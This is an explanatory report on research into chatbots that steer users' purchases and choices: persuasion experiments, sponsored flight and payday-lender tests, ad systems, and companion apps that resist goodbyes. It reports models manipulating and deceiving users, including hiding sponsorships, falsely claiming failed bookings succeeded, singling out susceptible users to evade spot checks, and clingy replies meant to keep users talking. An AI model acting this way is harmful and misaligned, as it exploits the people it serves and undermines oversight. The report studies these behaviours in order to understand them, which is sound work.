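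People moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of the financial decisions with the manipulative chatbot and 28.3% with the neutral one. For the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The abstract of an early version of the paper gives different financial figures, 62.3% and 35.8%. The figures above, from the results section, are more credible because they come from a table whose categories add up to 100% and they match the overall rate given elsewhere in the text. The abstract's figures would reduce the gap from 33 points to 26.5, which is still large.

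Users steered by a manipulative chatbot also lose the help a neutral one can give. Out of every 100 financial decisions, the neutral chatbot moved about 32 to the best option, while the manipulative chatbot moved about 5.

The 28 in 100 that got worse with a neutral adviser are a reason to treat the method with caution. Sabour and colleagues counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful move, and they acknowledge that the neutral chatbot may have been biased. Each group had only about 40 people, who answered for an imaginary customer and had nothing at stake.

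The Google DeepMind research by Akbulut and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its covert goals in the system prompt, was much larger. It consisted of nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary 1,000 dollars or pounds, or 100,000 rupees, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. In the policy studies, they gave their view of a proposal under debate in their country. Afterwards they could act on their decision, for instance by staking a small bonus on their investment plan or giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement.

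A comparison group read cards instead of talking to a chatbot. Like the chatbot, the cards were one-sided, with favourable points about one fund and unfavourable points about the other. The study therefore measured the chatbot's effect relative to biased written information.

Akbulut and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. When the chatbot had instructions to use manipulative tactics, 327 of the people whose first investment plan went against its goal switched to the fund it was promoting and 175 did not, for odds of 1.87. Among card readers, 153 switched and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. This does not mean that people were 3.4 times as likely to switch, since 65% switched with the chatbot and 35% with the cards.

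An odds ratio of 1 means the chatbot did no better than the cards. In each cell below, the first figure is for the chatbot told to use manipulative tactics. The second is for the chatbot given only a covert goal and told not to deceive.

| Outcome | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the same view much more strongly | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.46 / 1.39 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 3.44 / 3.05 | 2.10 / 1.83 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
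| Agreed to a further step, such as seeing an adviser or signing a petition | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed some of their bonus | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The chatbot changed opinions more than it changed actions. In finance, 62% of the people who talked to the more manipulative chatbot staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In health, 11% paid for a trial of the supplement, compared with 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

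Akbulut and colleagues suggest several reasons why the chatbot did so much better in finance. Conversation may have helped people understand the technical details of the funds, because a chatbot can explain further when someone is confused and a card cannot. In health, the model's safety training may have made it stick closely to the text in its instructions. Participants there found it more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful than those in the other two subjects did.

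The cards also explain much of why the odds ratios for health were low. In the health studies they were reviews from a focus group ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), and they worked very well. About 58% of the card readers who already leaned towards the promoted supplement came to favour it much more strongly, compared with 17% of the equivalent group in finance. With the more manipulative chatbot the shares were 59% in health and 49% in finance, so by this measure people moved more in health. The low odds ratios show that the chatbot added little to a page of enthusiastic reviews, and they are poor evidence that people are hard to influence about their health.

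### Which methods worked

There is only weak evidence that a chatbot has more influence when it uses recognised manipulative tactics. In Sabour's experiment, adding the list of eleven tactics made no significant difference to how often people moved to a harmful option.

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. They found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the one given only a covert goal. Yet the two chatbots did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced on policy. In finance, the instructions to manipulate led more people to strengthen their existing views, but not significantly more to switch. In health, the instructions clearly increased switching, with 55%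 of people changing their choice compared with 41% without them.

Chatbots tended to influence users less in conversations where they appealed to fear or guilt, and more where they cast doubt on the user's sources of information or blamed some other group. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may use guilt because the user is already resisting. The count of these tactics is also uncertain, because the model that counted them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with ordinary readers on only 57% of a harder set.

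Salvi and colleagues' analysis of what their chatbots wrote suggests why open pressure adds so little. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book extravagantly and described it at much greater length than the others. But sales were more closely linked to how the chatbots treated the unsponsored books. They attached caveats to these books or dismissed them in a flat line that gave no reason to read them, and conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. Provably false claims were rare.

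A chatbot with a side to promote can therefore influence a choice mainly through what it emphasises and what it leaves out. Tests that count manipulative cues can miss this. None of Akbulut's eight cues covers a dull description of a rival product, so a chatbot that steered shoppers as effectively as Salvi's could pass.

Personalisation had the next strongest link to sales. The chatbots tied the sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes far more often than the other books. This is good service in a bookshop, but the worry is that a company could use what it knows about someone to find the argument she is least able to resist.

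Studies disagree on whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an earlier debate experiment in which GPT-4 became significantly more persuasive when it had facts such as a participant's age and education. With those facts, its odds of raising agreement were 81.7% higher than a human debater's. But *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a study of 77,000 people in which personalisation did not work as a persuasive strategy. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both, so a company that guesses at people's traits risks doing worse than if it had not personalised at all.

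Personalised wording probably adds little persuasive power on average, but most of the experiments gave the model a few demographic facts or personality scores and had it argue for a fixed conclusion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had tested personalisation, and noted that most of the research used simplified, one-off situations. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation may know that a user has missed two rent payments and hasn't told her husband. A company could use that to decide what to offer her, when to offer it and how to phrase it. Tests of tailored wording are weak evidence of how much this would influence her.

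### Who notices, and what a label does

Only 22.3% of the people who used Salvi's persuading chatbot said afterwards that they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who did notice correctly named the promoted books about 80% of the time. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, the share who noticed fell to 14.6%.

Out of every 1,000 people who used the openly persuading chatbot, 612 took a sponsored book and 223 noticed something. Even if everyone who noticed also took a sponsored book, at least 389 people took one without noticing anything. For the chatbot that hid its intent, the same calculation gives at least 261. Hiding the persuasion reduced sponsored sales by about a third, so a company that fears exposure has to weigh secrecy against sales.

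Sabour and colleagues looked for signs of suspicion in participants' comments rather than asking about manipulation directly. In the financial decisions, 5 of the 38 people with the manipulative chatbot mentioned some hidden influence, as did 11 of the 38 whose chatbot also had the list of tactics. Suspicion was rarer with the emotional problems, at no more than one person in ten. Most people in every group called their chatbot helpful.

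In Salvi's experiment, labels and a warning reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, because the experiment was sized to detect a difference of about 10 points, and the margins of error are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. But even with a fall of 12 points, people using the labelled chatbot would choose sponsored books at more than twice the rate of people using the search page.

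The labels didn't make people much better at recognising the steering either. Salvi and colleagues scored detection as the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. The average score was 17.9% without labels and 35.1% with them, even though the labels were on the screen throughout. Participants were asked about bias, and some may have seen a label without thinking of it as bias.

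Other studies of warnings have had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested about 1,500 people who discussed public policy with a chatbot, and found that disclosing its intent to persuade made it less persuasive. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI added little information, since 98% of those who saw no label already knew. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), about 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Warnings that it was sycophantic changed their opinion of the chatbot but not its effect on them.

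A warning about a chatbot's bias may work better when people can use it to judge what the chatbot says. Someone who learns that a chatbot is meant to turn her against a policy knows there is another side and can discount what she hears. But when a shopper learns that one of five books is sponsored, she still knows nothing about the other four except what the chatbot told her. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot disparaged the unsponsored books just as much when sponsorship was labelled, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

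### From the experiments to real customers

The participants in all three experiments had little to lose. That probably made them easier to steer, since people take more care over a mortgage than over a free book. But a mortgage is also harder to judge, so a borrower may rely more on advice. None of the experiments can show which effect is stronger.

The studies also limited participants' access to other sources of advice. Salvi and colleagues told people not to look up the books online, participants in Akbulut's policy studies could not leave the browser window, and Sabour's products had no brand names to search for. A real customer can read reviews, ask her sister or wait a day before deciding, but she may see no need to if she trusts her chatbot.

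Salvi's participants typically finished in about 11 minutes, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot's influence changes over months. Users might come to trust it more, or they might buy something bad on its advice and trust it less. None of these studies tested a companion chatbot, which has other ways to keep users, such as sending an emotional message when they try to leave.

A determined company could probably achieve larger effects than these experiments found. The sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser would pay to reach the readers most likely to want its book. For ethical reasons, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, who may be among the easiest to exploit. All three teams used general-purpose models with a few lines of instruction, while a company can train a model specifically to sell.

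In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) describes a trial of his own firm's sales chatbot, Javo, on 100 live websites. The software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, a general-purpose model in the same chat window, or no AI chatbot (on some sites, human staff). Javo's training rewarded replies that had come before a sale, a booking or some other sign of progress. Offering Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo turned 21.6% more into customers than the general-purpose model did.

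This is good evidence that chatbots change what real customers buy, but much weaker evidence of harm. Visitors knew they were on a seller's website, the chatbot introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant, and returns and complaints stayed within limits set in advance. On the financial sites, the chatbot could book consultations but not recommend investments. The 10% rise in revenue also differs from Salvi's result because it measures spending across all visitors, including those who never opened the chat, while Salvi's figures show which item people picked.

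Tannenbaum's result suggests that people have become less wary of machines. He cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. His own chatbot was identified to customers as a bot and sold about as well as human staff. The products and customers differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

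Sales rose in other field trials too. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), an online retailer tested seven uses of generative AI on its customers and products, with up to 13 million subjects in a single trial. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, with no increase in returns. Chatbots may increase purchases even without a sales goal. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries made the reviews sound more positive.

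All these trials counted sales, and a sale can be good or bad for the buyer. To test whether steering harms people, a company that already takes money for recommendations could stop those payments for a random group of users and leave the rest of the chatbot unchanged. This would be easier to justify than Sabour's method because nobody would receive worse advice than before. The researchers would then compare what the two groups paid in total, including fees and renewals, and whether cheaper products would have met the needs users described. They would have to follow users for months, since a subscription trap costs nothing on the first day, and record who had checked the advice elsewhere.

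A large chatbot has enough users to measure even small effects on their choices. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% in the share of people choosing a sponsored product would take about 26,000 users in each group, and a large chatbot gets that many in minutes. An effect that small would still change 100,000 decisions among 10 million users.

Outside researchers have limited access to the evidence, because the companies hold the conversations and know who paid for what. *Straight to the Product* (2026) partly got around this by using a panel of people who had agreed to share their browsing, searches and conversations with AI assistants. Such records can show what someone bought after asking for advice, but they cannot easily show that the advice caused the purchase, since many people who ask a chatbot about a product were about to buy it anyway.

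## Whether chatbots put the company's interest before the user's

In the experiments with books and investment plans, researchers told the chatbot which choice to promote. Companies can make a chatbot's answers serve their own interests in several ways, some much harder to see. Suppose a man asks a chatbot which suitcase to buy, and the company that runs the chatbot earns money from one of the brands.

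The company can show an ad in a labelled box under the chatbot's reply. The chatbot writes the reply, and a separate system reads the conversation and picks the ad. As long as the two systems stay separate, the user gets the same reply as if nobody had paid for an ad.

The company can also name the brand as a sponsor in the system prompt and instruct the model to favour it. The model then writes a single answer in response to both that instruction and the user's question.

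The company can also build its interest into training. It scores the model's replies by whether users pressed thumbs-up, kept talking or bought something, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. After enough rounds, the model may favour the profitable suitcase without being instructed to. Comparing its answers with and without a line in the system prompt would not reveal this preference, because it is in the model itself.

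### A sponsored flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when a system prompt names sponsors. They used 23 models from seven families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the test, so the rates describe an earlier generation. Wu and colleagues started from seven things a chatbot might do that help the company at the user's expense:

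- recommend the more expensive of two equal products because it is sponsored
- interrupt a purchase the user has asked for to suggest a sponsor's product
- describe the sponsored product with lies or flowery language
- leave out the fact that a recommendation is sponsored
- hide a flaw in the sponsored product
- send the user to a sponsor for a task the chatbot could do itself
- recommend a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user.

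In the main experiment, the model played the assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model could offer two economy flights with similar schedules. The ordinary flight cost $500 to $699 and the sponsored one $1,200 to $1,500, usually more than double, although Wu and colleagues call it almost twice as expensive. The system prompt included requests to favour the sponsors, such as "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". Wu and colleagues intended this as a suggestion that a model could decline to follow.

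Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer had already picked the cheaper airline and asked the chatbot to book it. Wu and colleagues counted how often the chatbot brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and how often it then failed to mention the sponsorship. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest rates across richer and poorer customers, with and without step-by-step reasoning by the chatbot.

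| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up after the customer chose another | Then left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight least often, but when it mentioned that flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. It described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had chosen at most 4% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the sponsorship more often than the other models in the table, but it described the sponsored flight more favourably than the customer's choice at least 93% of the time. A rule that only required disclosure would therefore do little to stop Grok from promoting sponsored flights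 this way.

Wu and colleagues call the missing disclosure "concealment", which is a strong word because the prompt contained no instruction to disclose and a real website could add the label itself. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. Newer models rarely left out the price, whereas the old GPT-3.5 did so at least 83% of the time. As with Salvi's sponsored books, the chatbots influenced the choice far more through emphasis and omission than through false statements.

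### Richer and poorer customers

The models also received a line describing the customer as either well-off (a neurosurgeon or a partner in a consulting firm) or poorer (a fast-food or warehouse worker). On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer customers 48.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had the widest gaps, and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost none.

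The two groups differed in their reasons for travelling as well as in income. The well-off customers were flying to a concert or a summer holiday, while the poorer ones had to help a sibling or deal with a crisis at work. Some of the gap may therefore be a response to the emergency rather than to income.

A follow-up experiment gave the models actual figures for the customer's wealth and the website's commission. Wu and colleagues fitted the results to this formula:

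probability of recommending the sponsored flight = σ( α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare )

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The term α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, β measures how much it responds to the cost for the customer, and γ measures how much it responds to the company's commission. The $750 difference between fares of $600 and $1,350 is 15% of a customer's wealth if they have $5,000, but less than 0.4% if they have $200,000. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded weakly or inconsistently to the commission.

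*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 and found the same pattern. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. Most of that increase came between $500 and $5,000, the range in which the customer becomes able to afford the ticket.

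The models promoted the sponsor because the prompt asked them to, and did so about as readily for a commission of 1% of the fare as for 20%. A sponsorship line in the prompt therefore has a strong effect even when little money is involved.

A company could try to correct this by adding another line to the prompt that tells the model to act only in the customer's interest. In Wu's tests, this reduced sponsored recommendations from most models, though often not to zero. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A company would therefore have to test whether the instruction works on the model it uses.

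### A payday lender for someone short of rent

In their last experiment, Wu and colleagues studied sponsors that the user does not need or would be better off without. In the system prompt, they asked a general assistant to promote certain companies when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit".

In one version, a student asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 also mentioned a sponsor in 25% of its replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

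In the other version, the sponsors were two payday lenders, which offer small, short-term loans at very high cost. The users had money troubles, such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent, being unable to afford insulin for a younger brother, or having just gambled away their life savings. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the lenders in 0–1% of its replies. The other nine models did so at least 60% of the time, and two of them reached 100% in some conditions. The prompt's wording gave every model a reason to leave the lenders out, since a payday loan rarely benefits someone in these situations.

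GPT-5.1 therefore did best with the study services and badly with the lenders, while Claude did the opposite. Testing a model on harmless products is a poor way to predict how it will treat dangerous ones.

Maier and colleagues ran the payday test on twelve models and got even higher rates. Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and ten models whose weights anyone can download did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because a program searched the replies for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", and would also have counted a warning to avoid payday loans. Maier and colleagues put such mistakes below 2% after checking 30 replies by hand, but that is too few to establish a rate that low. Even if one in ten were a mistake, the models would still have promoted the lenders in the great majority of trials.

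### What a user can do about it

In Maier's version of the flight test, the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 17%, for a small Microsoft model, to 81%, for one from Alibaba. All ten recommended it more often to well-off customers. Wu's central finding therefore holds for models that were not in the original test.

The exact rates are less certain. Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same 1,000 replies, and the share counted as sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on the classifier. They also report a close match with Wu on GPT-3.5's basic tendency, 0.81 against 0.86, but the numbers seem to be on different scales. Their 0.81 corresponds to a probability of about 69%, while Wu's published values all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities already.

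Maier and colleagues then added a sentence to the customer's message. They tried four versions:

| What the customer asked for | Sponsored recommendations, ten downloadable models |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List all flights in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

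When the prompt asked for a table, the rate for the two OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero. Maier and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the table, but the prompt also told the model to pick the cheapest flight, and that instruction worked almost as well alone. Users may therefore do better to state what they want in terms a chatbot can't easily reinterpret. Asking which flight is cheapest, for example, leaves much less room to favor a sponsor than asking which flight to take.

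This remedy works only if the person knows to use it, and it worked here partly because the chatbot had information about both flights. A table cannot include a rival product if the company never gave the chatbot information about it. A table is also less useful when quality matters as much as price, as with a course or a doctor, because the chatbot then has to fill it in with its own judgements.

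Asking for a comparison table does not protect people from harmful products. A comparison helps someone who has already decided to buy something and wants the best version of it. The woman who is short of rent needs to know whether to borrow at all, and even a neutral table of payday lenders would lead her to a payday lender. She might do better to ask her landlord for another week, which would not appear in the table. Maier and colleagues add that people in distress cannot shop around, and conclude that safety training is the only control left, but a company can also refuse payday lenders as sponsors. Both remedies depend on the company, and users have no similar request they can make to protect themselves.

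### Training for approval or sales

Wu and Maier tested only prompts. Other researchers have trained models on users' reactions to see what they would learn, though with simulated users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), trained small models to earn a thumbs-up from users played by another language model. The models learned to get approval by deceiving users, for instance by telling them that a failed booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, so an ordinary spot check would probably miss the problem. Extra safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

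In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford ran a similar experiment on sales, training models to write product pitches that simulated shoppers would prefer. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. Real shoppers may be harder to fool than simulated ones, and they can complain or return a product. But both experiments show how a company could produce a manipulative chatbot without asking for one.

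In a milder case involving a real product, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days in April 2025 because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI's account is unusual because companies seldom publish what their training rewards.

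Companies also train chatbots on sales, as Tannenbaum's firm did with Javo. Customers expect a sales pitch on a seller's own website, but a general-purpose assistant trained the same way would be more troubling, because people come to it for advice.

### The ads on sale today

The large companies mostly sell advertisements that appear beside the chatbot's answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviewed the companies' public documentation as of May 2026 and found no system that openly auctioned places inside the generated text. Such a system is easy enough to build. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) presents a chatbot that works products into its answers, and it mentioned one in 433 of 1,000 replies to prompts from real ChatGPT conversations.

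OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads carry a sponsored label, stay visually separate from the answer and do not influence it. Advertisers never see the conversation, but OpenAI chooses which ads to show based on the current topic, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a reach of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

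A different language model from the one writing the answer helps choose these ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that this model reads the chat and nominates candidate ads. The advertisers then compete in an auction, which Qiu and Mei note gives weight to relevance as well as price. The ad system runs separately, so ChatGPT can answer even if the ad service is down.

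Microsoft and Google place their ads somewhat closer to the answer. Qiu and Mei report that ads in Microsoft's Copilot appear below the reply, after what Microsoft calls an "ad voice" briefly explains how the ad relates to the conversation. Google sells ads above and below AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in some markets inside them. The ad is still a separate unit, but a reader skimming a summary has fewer cues to where the advice ends.

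Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus also carry ads, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). Anthropic has promised to keep advertising out of Claude.

### OpenAI's changing rules on health and money

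When OpenAI introduced the ads in February, it said they could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, the company stopped excluding medical, legal and financial advice by default, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that the February announcement still included the original promise in August, after OpenAI had updated the page three times.

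Under the 20 November version of its advertising rules, OpenAI can approve American advertisers case by case in categories including credit cards, mortgages, personal loans, investing services, health insurance, dietary supplements, medical tests and hospitals. It refuses ads for debt settlement and credit repair. Housing and job platforms may advertise their services, but not individual listings.

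Under separate rules, ChatGPT should show no ads when a user reveals a sensitive health condition, serious financial hardship, unstable housing, grief, loneliness or an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. These rules would cover several of the people in Wu's payday experiment if the system recognises their situation.

People often don't describe their situation. Someone who writes that she will be evicted on Friday should see no ad. But if someone in the same trouble only asks how to get a $500 loan quickly, her question looks like any other shopping query, and an approved lender's ad could appear under the answer.

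Ads are already common around commercial health questions. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking tools, entered 50,006 commercial prompts in July and got ads on 25.94% of them, and on 28.69% of those in its healthcare category. As Search Engine Journal points out, these were shopping-type queries, not accounts of personal illness, so the result does not show that OpenAI broke its own rules. To test whether OpenAI follows them, someone would have to write realistic conversations in which users gradually reveal their troubles, and count the ads.

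### Who sees the ads, and whether the answers stay independent

ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults who use the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription. People on more expensive plans see none, and free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. If advertising ever influenced the answers, the people who pay least would be affected.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on these two tiers. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) write in *Ads for Agents* that they know of only one audit of the ads in a working chatbot, by Lurie and others, which found that ChatGPT's ads appeared below the response and separate from the text. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, which apparently describes the same research, reports that retailers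 and information companies placed about 57% of the ads collected. The ads mostly promoted a company rather than a particular product, which leaves less room for an ad to closely match a piece of advice.

An audit of where ads appear supports OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate from answers, but it cannot confirm the company's promise that ads do not influence answers. Outsiders could test for influence by putting the same questions to the free version and to a paid plan without ads. If the free version recommended advertisers more often, that would be evidence that ads influence its answers.

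If there were no difference, the same commercially trained model could still be serving both plans. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, asked how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue. There is no evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT that way. But a company that sells ads in conversations earns more when conversations are longer, and it could train a model to prolong them without any advertiser influencing the answers.

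The separation between ads and answers is already weaker outside the large companies' own ad systems. Chatbots increasingly use outside tools, for instance to search a shop's stock, and these tools can include paid items in their results. The ads then become part of the model's input, and the model's output determines which of them reach the user. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues checked 101,363 publicly reachable tool servers and found signs of advertising on 0.57% of them. Only 9.3% of the ads they collected had an explicit sponsored label. Most of the ads they could trace came from the tool's own operator, usually as a link that earned the operator a commission.

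This kind of advertising is still rare, but it can put a seller's interest into an answer without the chatbot company's involvement. The chatbot can't disclose a sponsorship that isn't labeled, and it can omit the label even when there is one, as the models in Wu's experiment often did.

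## Whether companion chatbots exploit attachment

A companion chatbot can serve its company's interests without recommending anything, by keeping the user talking or bringing her back the next day. Many users grow fond of their companions, and critics say that companies exploit this attachment, first to hold people's attention and then to influence what they buy, what they reveal and whose advice they take. There is good evidence that some apps try to stop people from leaving a conversation, but the evidence that companies use attachment to influence these other decisions is much weaker.

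### Why longer use pays

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and longer conversations leave room for more ads. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Three (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) carried ads, and all but one of the six sold premium extras.

Subscriptions reward long use less directly. A user on a flat monthly fee pays the same however long she chats, and longer chats cost the company more because every reply uses computing power. But the company gains if the habit leads her to renew. At a hypothetical $10 a month, a user who stays for two years pays $240, compared with $20 for one who leaves after two months.

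Heavy use of a companion chatbot doesn't guarantee a profit. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the app, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The company still filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It partly blamed legal costs, but its filings portrayed a business that would have been unsustainable even without them, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

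### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye before leaving in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general-purpose chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. The share rose above half among the longest conversations. The company can tell from a goodbye exactly when it is about to lose a user's attention.

To find out how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers held 200 conversations on each of the six apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the user's messages. After four exchanges they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

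PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one), never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, the rate across all 1,200 farewells was 31%.

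Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave. It is weaker evidence that the pursuit of revenue explains the other apps' behavior, because Flourish also differs from them in purpose and audience. Chai carried ads and Replika did not, yet Chai had a lower rate of clingy replies. Users create the characters on some of the apps, so a clingy reply may come from a user's script for a jealous boyfriend. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies come from training, from instructions or from neither. Whatever the cause, any of these companies could count its own chatbots' clingy replies as easily as the researchers did.

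### What the replies do to people

The researchers then ran three experiments with about 3,460 American adults (the paper's abstract says 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people were paid to chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion chatbot built on GPT-4, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics copied from the apps. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

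In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the results with those of the audit.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain farewell) | – | – | 0.23 | 46 |
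| Hinting at something the user will miss | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Holding the user back | "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Saying it is too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
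| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.)

All five tactics kept people in the chat for longer. The hint worked best and produced the paper's headline result of up to 14 times more engagement. That multiple is large mainly because hardly anyone writes again after a polite farewell. In absolute terms, the hint extended the chat by 82 seconds and between three and four messages.

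Curiosity accounted for part of the extra engagement after the hint. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after every tactic, but not for the extra time. Enjoyment and guilt made no significant difference.

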